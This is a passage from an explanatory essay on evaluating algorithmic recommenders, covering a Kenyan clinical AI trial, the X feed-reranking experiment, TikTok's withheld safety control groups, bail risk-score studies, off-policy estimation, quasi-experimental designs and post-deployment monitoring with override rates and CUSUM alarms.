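| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
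| Better-rated diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better-rated treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Patient satisfaction (median, out of 5) | 4 | 4 | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |

Clinicians with the tool wrote down better diagnoses and plans, and their patients were equally satisfied. The effect on treatment failure remained uncertain. In a later analysis, antibiotics cost 15 US cents less per patient with the tool, and the model cost 4 cents to run, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

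Agweyu and colleagues also tested nine outcomes in the care of particular conditions, such as whether children with malnutrition saw a nutritionist. Only one differed significantly: clinicians with the tool classed fewer patients as at risk of diabetes than clinicians without it (50% against 54%). The researchers suggest that the tool had recognised some of these patients as already having diabetes. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

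The raw and adjusted figures probably disagree because the clinics were split unevenly between the groups. The table below shows how this can reverse a result, using the real numbers of patients at the Zimmerman and Pipeline clinics and invented failure rates.

| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 3% of 1,088 | 4% of 401 |
| Pipeline | 0.75% of 90 | 1% of 585 |
| Both clinics | 2.8% | 2.2% |

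The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but most of the patients it is used for come from the clinic where failure is more common. Combining the clinics' results therefore makes the tool look harmful, just as the severe cases did in the first section's example. The adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic, and it also accounts for differences between clinicians.

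Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, so this explanation is an inference. It fits their finding that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. The agreement between clinics is weaker evidence than it seems, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjusted figure is still the better one to use, because the main analysis included adjusting for clinic. Randomising clinicians separately within each clinic would have avoided most of the problem.

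**"No significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect".** The adjusted result has a p-value of 0.13, which means a tool with no effect would produce a difference at least this large in about 13% of such trials. That is too often to rule out chance. But the interval from 0.55 to 1.08 covers everything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, and most of that range is a reduction. The data support the statement in the paper's abstract that any benefit is probably modest, but not its earlier statement that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure".

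The same caution applies to the abstract's claim that the tool was safe. There were so few deaths and hospital admissions that the results fit anything from a 70% reduction in their odds to a near doubling. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the trial could not establish equal safety. To establish it, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how much worse the recommender could be and still be acceptable, then check that the whole interval stays within that limit. If Penda had set a limit of two extra treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the trial's estimate of at most one extra would have met it. Nobody set such a limit, and one chosen now could be picked to fit the result.

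Better treatment plans may also have little effect on patients' outcomes in primary care. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many of these patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. A patient with a cold will recover even if the clinician chooses the wrong medicine.

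### An earlier study with better-looking results

The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 of Penda's clinics. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had AI Consult. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

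Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians, but the study's label, "cluster-assigned", doesn't establish that they were chosen at random. If managers picked them, or if clinicians volunteered, the better clinicians might have been more likely to get the tool. Readers can attribute the drop in errors to the tool only if the assignment was random. The later trial makes an effect on the notes more believable, because it randomised clinicians and also found better diagnoses and treatment plans.

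The two studies' main results are compatible because they measured different things. One study's figures imply that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by about 5.5 percentage points, from roughly a third of visits. Detecting that reduction would take about 1,100 visits per group before allowing for clustering, a tenth of the number needed to detect a half-point fall in treatment failure. Because effects on notes are much easier to measure than effects on patients, evaluators may end up with impressive results about the less important outcome.

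Notes are also only a proxy for care, and the tool can improve them directly. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in missing details, and a doctor who reads the notes can't tell whether the clinician never asked a question or asked it and didn't record the answer. History-taking errors fell by 32%, more than any other kind, as one would expect if some of the improvement was in the writing. Treatment errors fell by 13% when doctors graded the visits and by 22% when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 and the model behind AI Consult both come from OpenAI, so they may apply similar standards for good notes.

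Seven of the study's authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI also gave Penda computing credits and technical help with developing AI Consult, but had no role in the later trial, which the Gates Foundation funded. Two of that trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Randomising without the operator

Outsiders can change what volunteers see on a platform, even though they can't change its algorithm. The extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube worked this way. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) describes an experiment that reordered posts instead. The researchers recruited 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. As each feed loaded in the browser, a language model scored its posts for antidemocratic attitudes and hostility towards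 political opponents.

In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for a randomly chosen group of participants and left the order alone for the rest. In a second, it moved them up for a randomly chosen group and again left the order alone for the rest. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with how much such feelings change in the United States over about three years.

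X didn't have to cooperate, so it couldn't choose the question or hold back the results. However, an extension can only rearrange posts that the platform has already sent, and it doesn't reach the phone app, where many people do most of their scrolling. The experiment also measured the effect of only one change to X's ranking, so it doesn't show whether X's feed is better or worse for people than a chronological one.

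Outsiders could run a randomised comparison by randomising who is invited to leave the algorithmic feed. Suppose they offer a random half of 4,000 volunteers a small payment to switch to the chronological feed for a month. In the invited group 40% switch, compared with 10% of the others, and average life satisfaction ends up 0.06 points higher than in the control group on a ten-point scale. If the invitation affects satisfaction only by making people switch, the effect of switching is $0.06/(0.40 - 0.10) = 0.2$ points. This is the effect on people who switch because of the payment, and they may differ from people who would never leave the algorithmic feed. The payment could also cheer people up by itself, so the control group should get the same amount for something unrelated.

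### TikTok's control groups

People in a control group usually miss very little, but they may be harmed if what they miss is a safeguard. In late 2021, TikTok developed a change to its algorithm that broke up repetitive runs of distressing videos. It began giving the safeguard to American users in early 2022 but withheld it from about 10% of them, roughly 15 million people, including minors.

The main evidence is an internal TikTok document from March 2023, which remains under court seal. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, reports that, according to the document, TikTok was weighing safety against being able to measure how the change affected its number of daily users and other core metrics. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, reports that the test ran for up to a year.

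The document also reviews the account of a 16-year-old boy in this group who died by suicide in February 2022, less than a month after TikTok randomly assigned him to it. The review found that his feed had contained a great deal of distressing material and that the safeguard had not applied to him "by design". Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* notes that these findings don't establish that TikTok caused his death. A review of a single account can't establish that, but comparing the 10% with everyone else could show the safeguard's average effect. In a US Senate (2026) letter, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok for the results of that comparison and the internal document. TikTok withheld the document, citing continuing court cases, according to the Slovenian article *Razkrili dokumente*.

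A second set of tests is so far only alleged, in New York's lawsuit against TikTok. The state's attorney general amended the complaint in August 2026, and the new version became public on 7 October. According to the complaint, TikTok ran three tests in 2023 of Algo Refresh, a button that is supposed to reset a user's recommendations. Some people who pressed the button got a placebo, so they believed they had reset their feeds when the algorithm had carried on as before. The placebo groups added up to more than 63,000 people, though some may have been counted more than once. TikTok allegedly measured the effect on time spent and advertising revenue. The complaint quotes a product manager who objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give users control. It says another employee defended the method as common practice.

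TikTok has broadly denied New York's claims. A spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment* said that the company, like most others, regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world, and that the lawsuit mischaracterises Algo Refresh. When Bloomberg first reported on the withheld safeguard, TikTok said it was deeply committed to users' safety and described its systems for detecting and removing harmful content.

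### When a control group is justified

Leaving some people without a new safeguard can't be wrong in itself, since everyone was without it the day before. If TikTok had tried the change on 10% of users first, nine times as many people would have gone without it, and probably nobody would have called that withholding. Safeguards can also fail or backfire. An algorithm that breaks up runs of sad videos might hide posts by people who have recovered, or push a lonely teenager towards something worse. The drugs for irregular heartbeats also once seemed obviously beneficial. Even the senators accept in their letter that testing for effectiveness is common practice.

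That defence depends on real uncertainty, which doctors call equipoise, about whether the safeguard helps the people in the test. Pixel Envy's blog post *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* argues that giving the change to 90% of users suggests TikTok already expected it to work. This isn't proof, because a company might have doubts about a feature it launches widely. But the document's stated reason for the control group was to measure usage. If TikTok was confident that the safeguard protected people and unsure only about how it would affect the business, the control group bore a risk for the company's benefit.

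The group was also far larger than such a measurement needs. If 60% of users open the app on a given day, a control group of 500,000 could detect a change of about 0.2 percentage points in that share, and a group of 15 million could detect about 0.04. Much larger groups help measure rare and serious harms, but then the operator has to be looking for those harms and ready to stop the test. After its review, TikTok itself recommended withholding the safeguard from far fewer people for less time, according to Biometric Update.

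The alleged placebo tests are harder to defend. A placebo can separate the effect of a reset from the effect of believing one has happened, but patients in a drug trial know that they may get a placebo and have agreed to it. People who pressed Algo Refresh were trying to escape something in their feeds, and if the allegations are true, TikTok told them their feeds had been reset when they hadn't. It could have asked for volunteers who accepted that their reset might come a week late.

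The Kenyan trial shows how medicine handles these problems. An ethics committee approved it in advance. Patients gave written consent after learning that clinicians might use an AI tool. Children took part only if a guardian agreed, and those aged 12 or over had to agree as well. Anyone who needed emergency care was excluded. The researchers registered the trial publicly, so others could notice if they withheld an unwelcome result.

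A platform doesn't need written consent for every change to the colour of a button, because the risk is minimal and asking each time would be impracticable. Medical ethics committees can waive consent under the same conditions. A test that withholds protection against self-harm content doesn't meet them, so the platform should ask adults to opt in and leave children out unless the research question is specifically about them. People independent of the product team should review the test beforehand. The platform could often avoid having an unprotected group by comparing a weaker version of the safeguard with a stronger one.

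Drug trials also often allow rescue treatment, in which a patient who gets much worse receives the working drug whatever group they are in. A platform could do the same automatically, for example by switching the safeguard on for anyone in the control group as soon as more than 5% of the videos recommended to them in a day concerned suicide or self-harm. The evaluator would still count these people in the control group, which would keep the comparison fair. The measured benefit would probably be smaller, because nobody in the control group would stay in the worst feeds for long.

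## Estimating effects when outcomes are missing or no experiment is possible

A court can't release defendants at random to find out who would offend, and many evaluators arrive after everyone has the recommender. In both cases, evaluators have to work with records that other people's decisions have shaped. Several methods can still estimate an effect from such records, but each depends on an assumption that the evaluator can only partly check.

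### Outcomes that decisions hide

When a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have offended if released. Likewise, a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. These are examples of the problem of selective labels, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues pointed out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that the cases with observed outcomes are not a random sample, which makes it harder to judge whether a model predicts well.

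Suppose a score rates 400 defendants as high-risk and 600 as low-risk. Judges have information that the score doesn't include, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Judge A releases all the low scorers and is good at spotting dangerous people among the high scorers. Judge B releases half of the high scorers at random but is good at spotting dangerous people among the low scorers.

| New offences | If everyone went free | Judge A's records | Judge B's records |
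|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Low score | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |

High scorers are actually five times as likely to offend as low scorers. They look only twice as likely in judge A's records, which makes the score seem weak, and 25 times as likely in judge B's, which makes it seem superb. If a court replaced judge B with the score and released all 600 low scorers, it would expect 12 offences but see 60.

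An evaluator who has only judge A's records can start by working out what the missing outcomes could be. Judge A detained 200 of the 400 high scorers, and 40 of the 200 released offended. Anywhere from none to all of the detained people might have offended if released, so the true rate for high scorers is between 10% and 60%. Narrowing that range requires more data or an assumption.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

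Lakkaraju and colleagues got more data with a method they called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a court assigns cases by rota, so that a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 offend, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 84 offend.

The evaluator takes the 900 people whom the lenient judge released and removes the 200 with the highest scores, as if the court had detained them. If 79 of those 200 offended, the remaining 700 committed 56 offences. The lenient judge and the score together would have released as many people as the strict judge, with 28 fewer offences. The evaluator doesn't have to guess any missing outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 900 people.

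In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used the same idea to study bail decisions in New York City. They also simulated releasing people according to their predicted risk, which could have cut pretrial misconduct by up to about 25% without detaining more people, or detention by up to about 42% without more misconduct. The simulation is less reliable than the comparison between judges because it depends on assumptions about how detained people would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues also warned that judges may care about more than the outcome an algorithm predicts. For example, a judge who releases a single parent despite a high risk of a missed court date may not be making a mistake.

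Contraction assumes the judges see similar defendants. The evaluator can compare the ages, charges and criminal records of everyone who came before each judge, including those detained. If the lenient judge mostly handled shoplifting, the comparison is useless. Even with similar defendants, the method can't test whether it would have been right to use the score to release any of the 100 people the lenient judge detained.

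Learning from lenient judges also fails if every judge detains the same kind of defendant, because no one sees what those defendants would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using the experts' shared decision in place of the missing outcome when their agreement probably reflects expertise. That may be reasonable when doctors agree about an obvious emergency. But judges can also agree because they share a prejudice, and a score trained on the filled-in data would then repeat it.

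### Randomising the advice and not the decision

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomized only whether the judge saw the advice, and left every decision to the judge. The assessment uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial.

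A judge can make two mistakes here. One is to give a signature bond to somebody who goes on to offend, which shows up in the records. The other is to demand cash bail from somebody who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, which nobody can observe. Random assignment still reveals whether the advice makes the hidden mistake more or less common, as these invented figures show:

| | Judge saw the advice | Judge did not see it |
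|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 170 | 160 |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 560 | 540 |
| Cash bail | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Random assignment made the two groups similar, so about the same number of people in each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. With the advice, the judge gave signature bonds to 20 more of these people, so the judge must have demanded cash bail from 20 fewer of them. We know this difference without knowing how many unnecessary bail decisions there were in either group. The judge also gave bonds to 10 more people who offended, so total mistakes fell by 10. The advice did more good than harm if an unnecessary bail decision is more than half as bad as a wrong release.

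The method assumes that the advice affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if judges told defendants what the score predicted and that changed how some of them behaved. Transcripts of a sample of hearings would show whether judges told them. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had to assume that advice in one case didn't influence the judge's decision in the next. They analysed only first arrests to make this more plausible, but a judge could still have applied what they learned from the score to cases without it.

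Evaluators should also check whether the advice changed any decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool for choosing employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool. The Wisconsin judge did respond a little, agreeing with the advice 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it (standard error 2.0).

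### What the Wisconsin trial can and can't show

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's mistakes, but the study was too small to detect a modest one. The standard error on the rate of mistakes was about 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate. They calculated that a trial with 2,000 cases would have only a 30% chance of detecting a five-point change. The results make a very large improvement unlikely, but there could still be a smaller one that would matter to a court.

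Nobody let the score decide a case alone, but the researchers could calculate what it would have recommended in each case and examine the cases where its recommendation differed from the judge's decision. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the score recommends cash bail for 200 people who got signature bonds from the judge. The records show that 150 of them stayed out of trouble and 50 offended. The score also recommends signature bonds for 100 people who got cash bail from the judge, and an unknown number $x$ of them would have stayed out of trouble.

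| Effect of replacing the judge with the score | Change | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary cash bail | $150 - x$ | 50 to 150 more |
| Wrong release | $(100 - x) - 50$ | 50 fewer to 50 more |
| All mistakes | $200 - 2x$ | 0 to 200 more |

In this example, the score would cause more unnecessary bail whatever the missing outcomes were, but it could increase or decrease wrong releases.

The real results followed a similar pattern. The score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail decisions, with no clear difference in wrong releases. The judge did better overall than the score alone if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release. Below that weight, the data for all defendants together didn't show which did better, so the abstract's claim that the score was less accurate is a little too strong. For non-white defendants, the score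 alone clearly made more mistakes even when the two kinds of error count equally.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same information to Llama 3, an open language model. Its decisions would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge's and included more mistakes in total. This is weak evidence about later, much more capable models.

Comparing the score only with the judge leaves out the option of ending cash bail. In a further analysis, giving everybody a signature bond did better than the judge's decisions if an unnecessary bail decision is more than about twice as bad as a wrong release. Someone who weighs the two errors this way should rank ending cash bail first, the judge second and the score third.

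All these calculations treat cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if bail would not have stopped them. Finding out whether bail prevents offences would require stronger assumptions or a different experiment.

### Reusing choices that were partly random

Many recommenders make some of their choices at random. A feed, for example, might occasionally show an unfamiliar kind of post to collect data on who likes it. An evaluator can treat these choices as a small experiment and estimate how a different rule would have performed, without showing users anything new.

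For each round $i$, the operator's log needs to contain the option shown, the probability $p_i$ with which the system chose it, and the outcome $y_i$. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the new rule would have shown the same option and 0 if not. The estimated value of the new rule is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i\,y_i}{p_i}.$$

Inverse-probability weighting counts each appearance of an option with a one in five chance of being shown five times, once for itself and four times for the similar rounds in which the system showed something else.

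Suppose a system shows option A with probability 80% and option B with probability 20%. In 1,000 rounds, it shows A 800 times, with 80 good outcomes, and B 200 times, with 40 good outcomes.

$$\text{Always A: } \frac{80/0.8}{1000} = 0.10 \qquad\qquad \text{Always B: } \frac{40/0.2}{1000} = 0.20$$

Ordinary averages would give the same answers, because the probabilities were the same in every round. The weights matter when the system shows B more often to some people, because those people might have had better outcomes whatever they saw.

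If the system shows B with only 1% probability, B appears about ten times in 1,000 rounds. Each good outcome then adds $1/(0.01 \times 1000) = 0.10$ to the estimate. If B's true value is 0.20, the standard error is about 0.14, compared with 0.03 when the system showed B a fifth of the time. The chance of seeing no good outcomes and estimating B's value as zero is 14%. Some evaluators cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but usually biases it.

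The method also assumes that the logged probabilities are correct. A simple check is to add up $s_i/p_i$ over all rounds and divide by $n$, which should give roughly 1. In the first example, B's 200 appearances give $200/0.2/1000 = 1$. If B had appeared 300 times, the result would be 1.5, and the evaluator would know that the log was wrong or incomplete. This check won't reveal spillovers, such as when a recommendation shown to one user affects what another user does.

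### Adding a prediction

A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's prediction of each outcome and then uses the random choices to correct it. If $q_i$ is the outcome the model predicts in round $i$ under the new rule, the estimate is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[q_i + \frac{s_i}{p_i}(y_i - q_i)\right].$$

Suppose a model predicts a 0.30 chance of a good outcome for B in every round, and the system shows B with probability 20%. The model predicts 60 good outcomes in the 200 rounds with B, but only 40 occur. The correction is $-20/0.2/1000 = -0.10$, which lowers the estimate from 0.30 to the correct value, 0.20.

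The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong. Comparing it with the estimates from the model alone and the weights alone is a useful check, because a large gap means the predictions are poor, the probabilities are wrong or there is too little data.

Good predictions also reduce the noise. Suppose B has a 1% chance of appearing, and the model predicts a 90% chance of a good outcome for a user. If the outcome is good, it adds only $(1 - 0.9)/(0.01 \times 1000) = 0.01$ to the estimate, compared with 0.10 without the model. Outcomes far from the predictions still move the estimate a lot, so a model that predicts roughly the same for everyone helps very little.

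### Options the system never tried

If the system never shows B, $p$ is zero and there are no outcomes from B to weight. More rounds without B would not help. The evaluator can still use a model to predict what B would have done, but has no outcomes to check the prediction against.

Records can also lack evidence about one group even when the overall figures look fine. If a feed showed videos about dieting to 20% of adults but no teenagers, its records would contain no evidence about how the videos affect teenagers. Evaluators should count how often each option appeared for each kind of person before estimating anything. Where an option is missing, they can restrict their conclusion to the people who had some chance of getting it.

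The operator can prevent the problem by adding a little randomness where it is safe. If B has a 1% chance of appearing in each round, collecting 200 appearances takes about 20,000 rounds. At 5%, it takes about 4,000. A court can't do this with people it believes to be dangerous, but it could randomise among borderline cases where judges would disagree anyway.

### When nobody recorded the probabilities

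People usually decide for themselves when to use a clinical tool, so no log contains the probability that they would. The evaluator can estimate it from what the records contain. In the first invented example about clinics, clinicians opened the tool for 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones. Using those shares as the probabilities gives a failure rate of

$$\frac{64/0.8 + 2/0.2}{2000} = 4.5\%$$

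with the tool. The same calculation gives 6% without it, which matches the result of adjusting for severity directly.

This again works only if the records contain every confounder, but the evaluator can calculate how strong a missing one would have to be to explain the result. Suppose that, after adjusting for severity, 60% of patients in the tool's group came with a relative, compared with 40% in the other group. For that difference to explain the whole gap between 4.5% and 6%, treatment would have to fail for 1.5% of accompanied patients and 9% of the rest. Clinicians can judge whether a sixfold difference is believable. If it isn't, having a relative present can't explain the whole gap by itself, although several smaller confounders together might.

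### Staggered rollouts

Operators often introduce a recommender in stages, which lets an evaluator compare places that have it with places still waiting. For example, if a network gives half of its clinics an advice tool in January and the rest in July, an evaluator can compare the two groups during the months in between.

| Failure rate | January–June last year | July–December last year | January–June this year |
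|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics that got the tool in January | 6.5% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Clinics still waiting | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |

After January, failures fell by 1.0 percentage point in the first group of clinics and by 0.3 points in those still waiting for the tool. The difference, −0.7 points, is called a difference-in-differences estimate of the tool's effect. The groups can start with different failure rates, but the method assumes that those rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

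The previous year's figures cast doubt on that. The clinics that went first improved by 0.5 points that year, before they had the tool, while the others improved by 0.1. If the first clinics would have kept improving by 0.4 points more than the others without the tool, it accounts for only about 0.3 of the 0.7 points. Managers often start with the keenest clinics, which may be improving anyway. They could avoid this by drawing lots for the order, which would turn the rollout into an experiment.

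The comparison becomes less reliable after July, when no clinics are still waiting for the tool. Comparing the later clinics with those that got the tool in January can give a result with the wrong sign. Suppose the later clinics improve by 0.7 points because of the tool, while the first group improves by another 0.8 because its clinicians are getting better at using it. The tool then appears to have made the later clinics 0.1 points worse. The evaluator should compare clinics only with others that don't yet have the tool, which means stopping the main comparison in July.

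### Score cut-offs

Some organisations act on a score only when it reaches a cut-off. If a hospital offers extra care to patients who score 60 or more, patients who score 59 and 60 are nearly alike, but only those who score 60 get the offer. The evaluator fits one line to the outcomes of patients below 60 and another to those of patients at 60 or above. If the first line reaches 20% emergency admissions at the cut-off and the second starts at 17%, the offer's estimated effect is a reduction of 3 percentage points. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design.

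This design assumes that nothing else changes at 60 and that nobody can adjust the score to get the offer. If 400 patients score 60 and only 150 score 59, staff have probably been raising some scores to 60. The evaluator should also look for a jump at 60 in things the offer couldn't have changed, such as age or last year's admissions, and for jumps in the outcome at scores like 50 or 70, where there should be none. Even if the design passes these checks, the result applies to patients near the cut-off, and the very ill may respond differently.

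*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared bail decisions on either side of a risk-score cut-off, before and after judges began receiving recommendations. From June 2011, judges in Kentucky received recommendations based on a defendant's risk score, which were lenient if the score was on the safer side of the cut-off. Earlier cases are a good check because any jump in lenient decisions at the cut-off before that date couldn't have come from the recommendations. For defendants near the cut-off, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%.

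Albright thinks the recommendations may have influenced judges partly by protecting them from blame if a released defendant offended. If so, judges would respond to the recommendation even when the score added no new information about the defendant, and the recommendation's accuracy would be a poor guide to its effect. The increase in leniency alone doesn't show whether defendants or the public were better off.

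### Before-and-after series

If everyone gets the recommender on the same day, the evaluator can compare outcomes after the launch with the earlier trend. Suppose a clinic network's treatment failure rate falls steadily from 6.0% in January to 5.5% in June, an average of 5.75%, and the network introduces the recommender in July. The average from July to December is 4.95%, which is 0.8 percentage points lower. But if the rate had kept falling by 0.1 points a month without the recommender, the average would have been 5.15%, so the recommender's estimated effect is a reduction of only 0.2 points.

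This assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed in July. The evaluator can test this by looking at an outcome that the tool couldn't have affected. If the tool gives no advice about broken bones, and failures in treating them also dropped 0.2 points below their trend, something else was probably responsible. The evaluator can also pretend that the launch happened in March or April and see whether the same method finds an effect then. The evaluator should also find out why the operator chose the launch date, because a network that buys a tool after an unusually bad month will probably improve whether or not the tool works.

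Recommenders are often introduced alongside other reforms. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state began using a risk score widely, but they warn that it is hard to separate such successes from broader changes in how prosecutors work. Simple comparisons can be unreliable, as studies of the score used in Wisconsin show. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe three before-and-after studies of reforms that included this score. Two found that the share of people judges released without bail rose by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no change in missed court dates or new crimes. The third found that missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new crimes from 20% to 15%.

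Randomisation doesn't separate the effects of changes that are always introduced together. In an experiment in Manhattan in the early 1960s, a simple risk tool and a programme of phone reminders together raised the share of defendants released without bail from 14% to 60%. The experiment could show the effect of the package, but not how much of it came from the tool. To find that out, an evaluator has to find places that adopted only one of the two, or persuade somebody to introduce them separately.

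## Monitoring the system after deployment

A recommender, its users and its setting all change after deployment, so even a good trial gradually becomes a poor guide to how the system performs now. Operators therefore need to keep measuring and to decide in advance what they will do if the results get worse.

### Why a good trial expires

The most obvious change is an update. A developer may replace the language model a clinic rents without the clinic doing anything. The people and data around the model also change, such as when a laboratory buys a new machine, a new infection spreads, or people learn which posts a feed promotes. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) cites studies suggesting that more than 90% of AI models can get worse with time. That figure doesn't show how much worse they get, and a small loss of accuracy may not matter.

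Professionals also come to rely on a tool. Suppose a recommender gives bad advice in 4% of visits, and clinicians in the trial notice three quarters of it, so bad advice affects care in 1% of visits. If two years of mostly good advice make them less careful and they notice only a quarter, bad advice affects care in 3% of visits, even though the model hasn't changed.

### What to watch

| Signal | Usual delay | What it can show | What it misses |
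|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Minutes to a day | Broken data, new kinds of user | Whether the advice got worse |
| Recommendations | Minutes, or days with grading | Sudden changes in the advice, and how much of it looks bad | What people did with it |
| Overrides | Hours to days | Whether professionals still follow the advice | Whether they should |
| Complaints | Days to months | Harms that nobody expected | How common they are |
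| Outcomes | Days to years | Whether people are doing better or worse | Whether the recommender is the reason |

Changes in a model's inputs give the earliest warning of harm but the weakest evidence of it. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients are likely to be hospitalised, so that nurses can contact them first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in one input in mid-2023. The input was each patient's latest blood test result for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. Researchers reran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shift. They concluded that the shift could have distorted the final risk scores if the model had given that input more weight. The shift was real, but it probably made little difference to patients.

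Usually, no single organisation sees all five signals. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that developers track the model's stability while the organisations using it track how it affects their work and their patients. It warns that each may hold data the other needs, so a clinic should specify in its contract who sends which data to whom.

If a model grades the recommendations, the grader can drift too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the grader rescore a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. Because the cases stay the same, any change in the scores comes from the grader. Clinicians should also review a sample of new cases, because the old ones can't show whether the grader still scores current patients' cases accurately.

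### What a low override rate means

An override rate is the share of recommendations that professionals reject. A low rate is reassuring if the advice is good and alarming if nobody is reading it. In this invented example, two clinics each receive 1,000 recommendations:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 50 | 150 |
| Bad ones overridden | 40 | 30 |
| Good ones overridden | 10 | 20 |
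| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Bad ones followed | 10 | 120 |

Clinicians follow 12 times as much bad advice in clinic B, but the override rates are identical. To tell the clinics apart, somebody has to grade a random sample of the advice, including advice clinicians followed. Response times can also help, because clinicians who accept a page of advice within two seconds can't have read it.

A change in the override rate can be more informative than the rate itself. If overrides fall from 15% to 5% while graders find as much bad advice as before, clinicians are probably paying less attention. If graders also find less bad advice, the tool may have improved. An operator should never set staff a target for overrides, because staff can meet it without thinking about the patient.

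### An alarm for a rising harm rate

Suppose doctors in a clinic network grade 100 random consultations a week and normally find harmful advice in 2% of them. The network wants to know quickly if the rate doubles to 4%, without investigating every week when the count is high by chance. A cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a good way to do this.

The score starts at zero and changes after each case. Each change is the logarithm of how much more likely that result would be at a 4% harm rate than at 2%:

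$$\text{harm: } \ln\frac{0.04}{0.02} = +0.693 \qquad\qquad \text{no harm: } \ln\frac{0.96}{0.98} = -0.021$$

The score never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 4. For example, one harm raises the score from 0 to 0.693. Twenty harmless cases then reduce it to about 0.27, and another harm raises it to about 0.97. Six harms close together are enough to set off the alarm. Without the floor at zero, a good year would build up a large negative score, and a later rise in harm would have to cancel it before the alarm could sound.

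After a real doubling, the score rises by an average of about 0.0079 per case. Dividing 4 by that gives a delay of roughly 500 cases. The actual average is nearer 410, because the floor limits how far a run of harmless cases can set the score back. A different threshold changes both the delay and the number of false alarms:

| Threshold | Average gap between false alarms at 2% | Average delay after a rise to 4% |
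|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,300 cases (8 months) | 290 cases (3 weeks) |
| 4 | 10,000 cases (2 years) | 410 cases (4 weeks) |
| 5 | 29,000 cases (5½ years) | 540 cases (5 weeks) |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about nine times rarer and adds less than three weeks to the delay. A network that can investigate an alarm in an afternoon might still prefer 3, particularly if the harm is serious.

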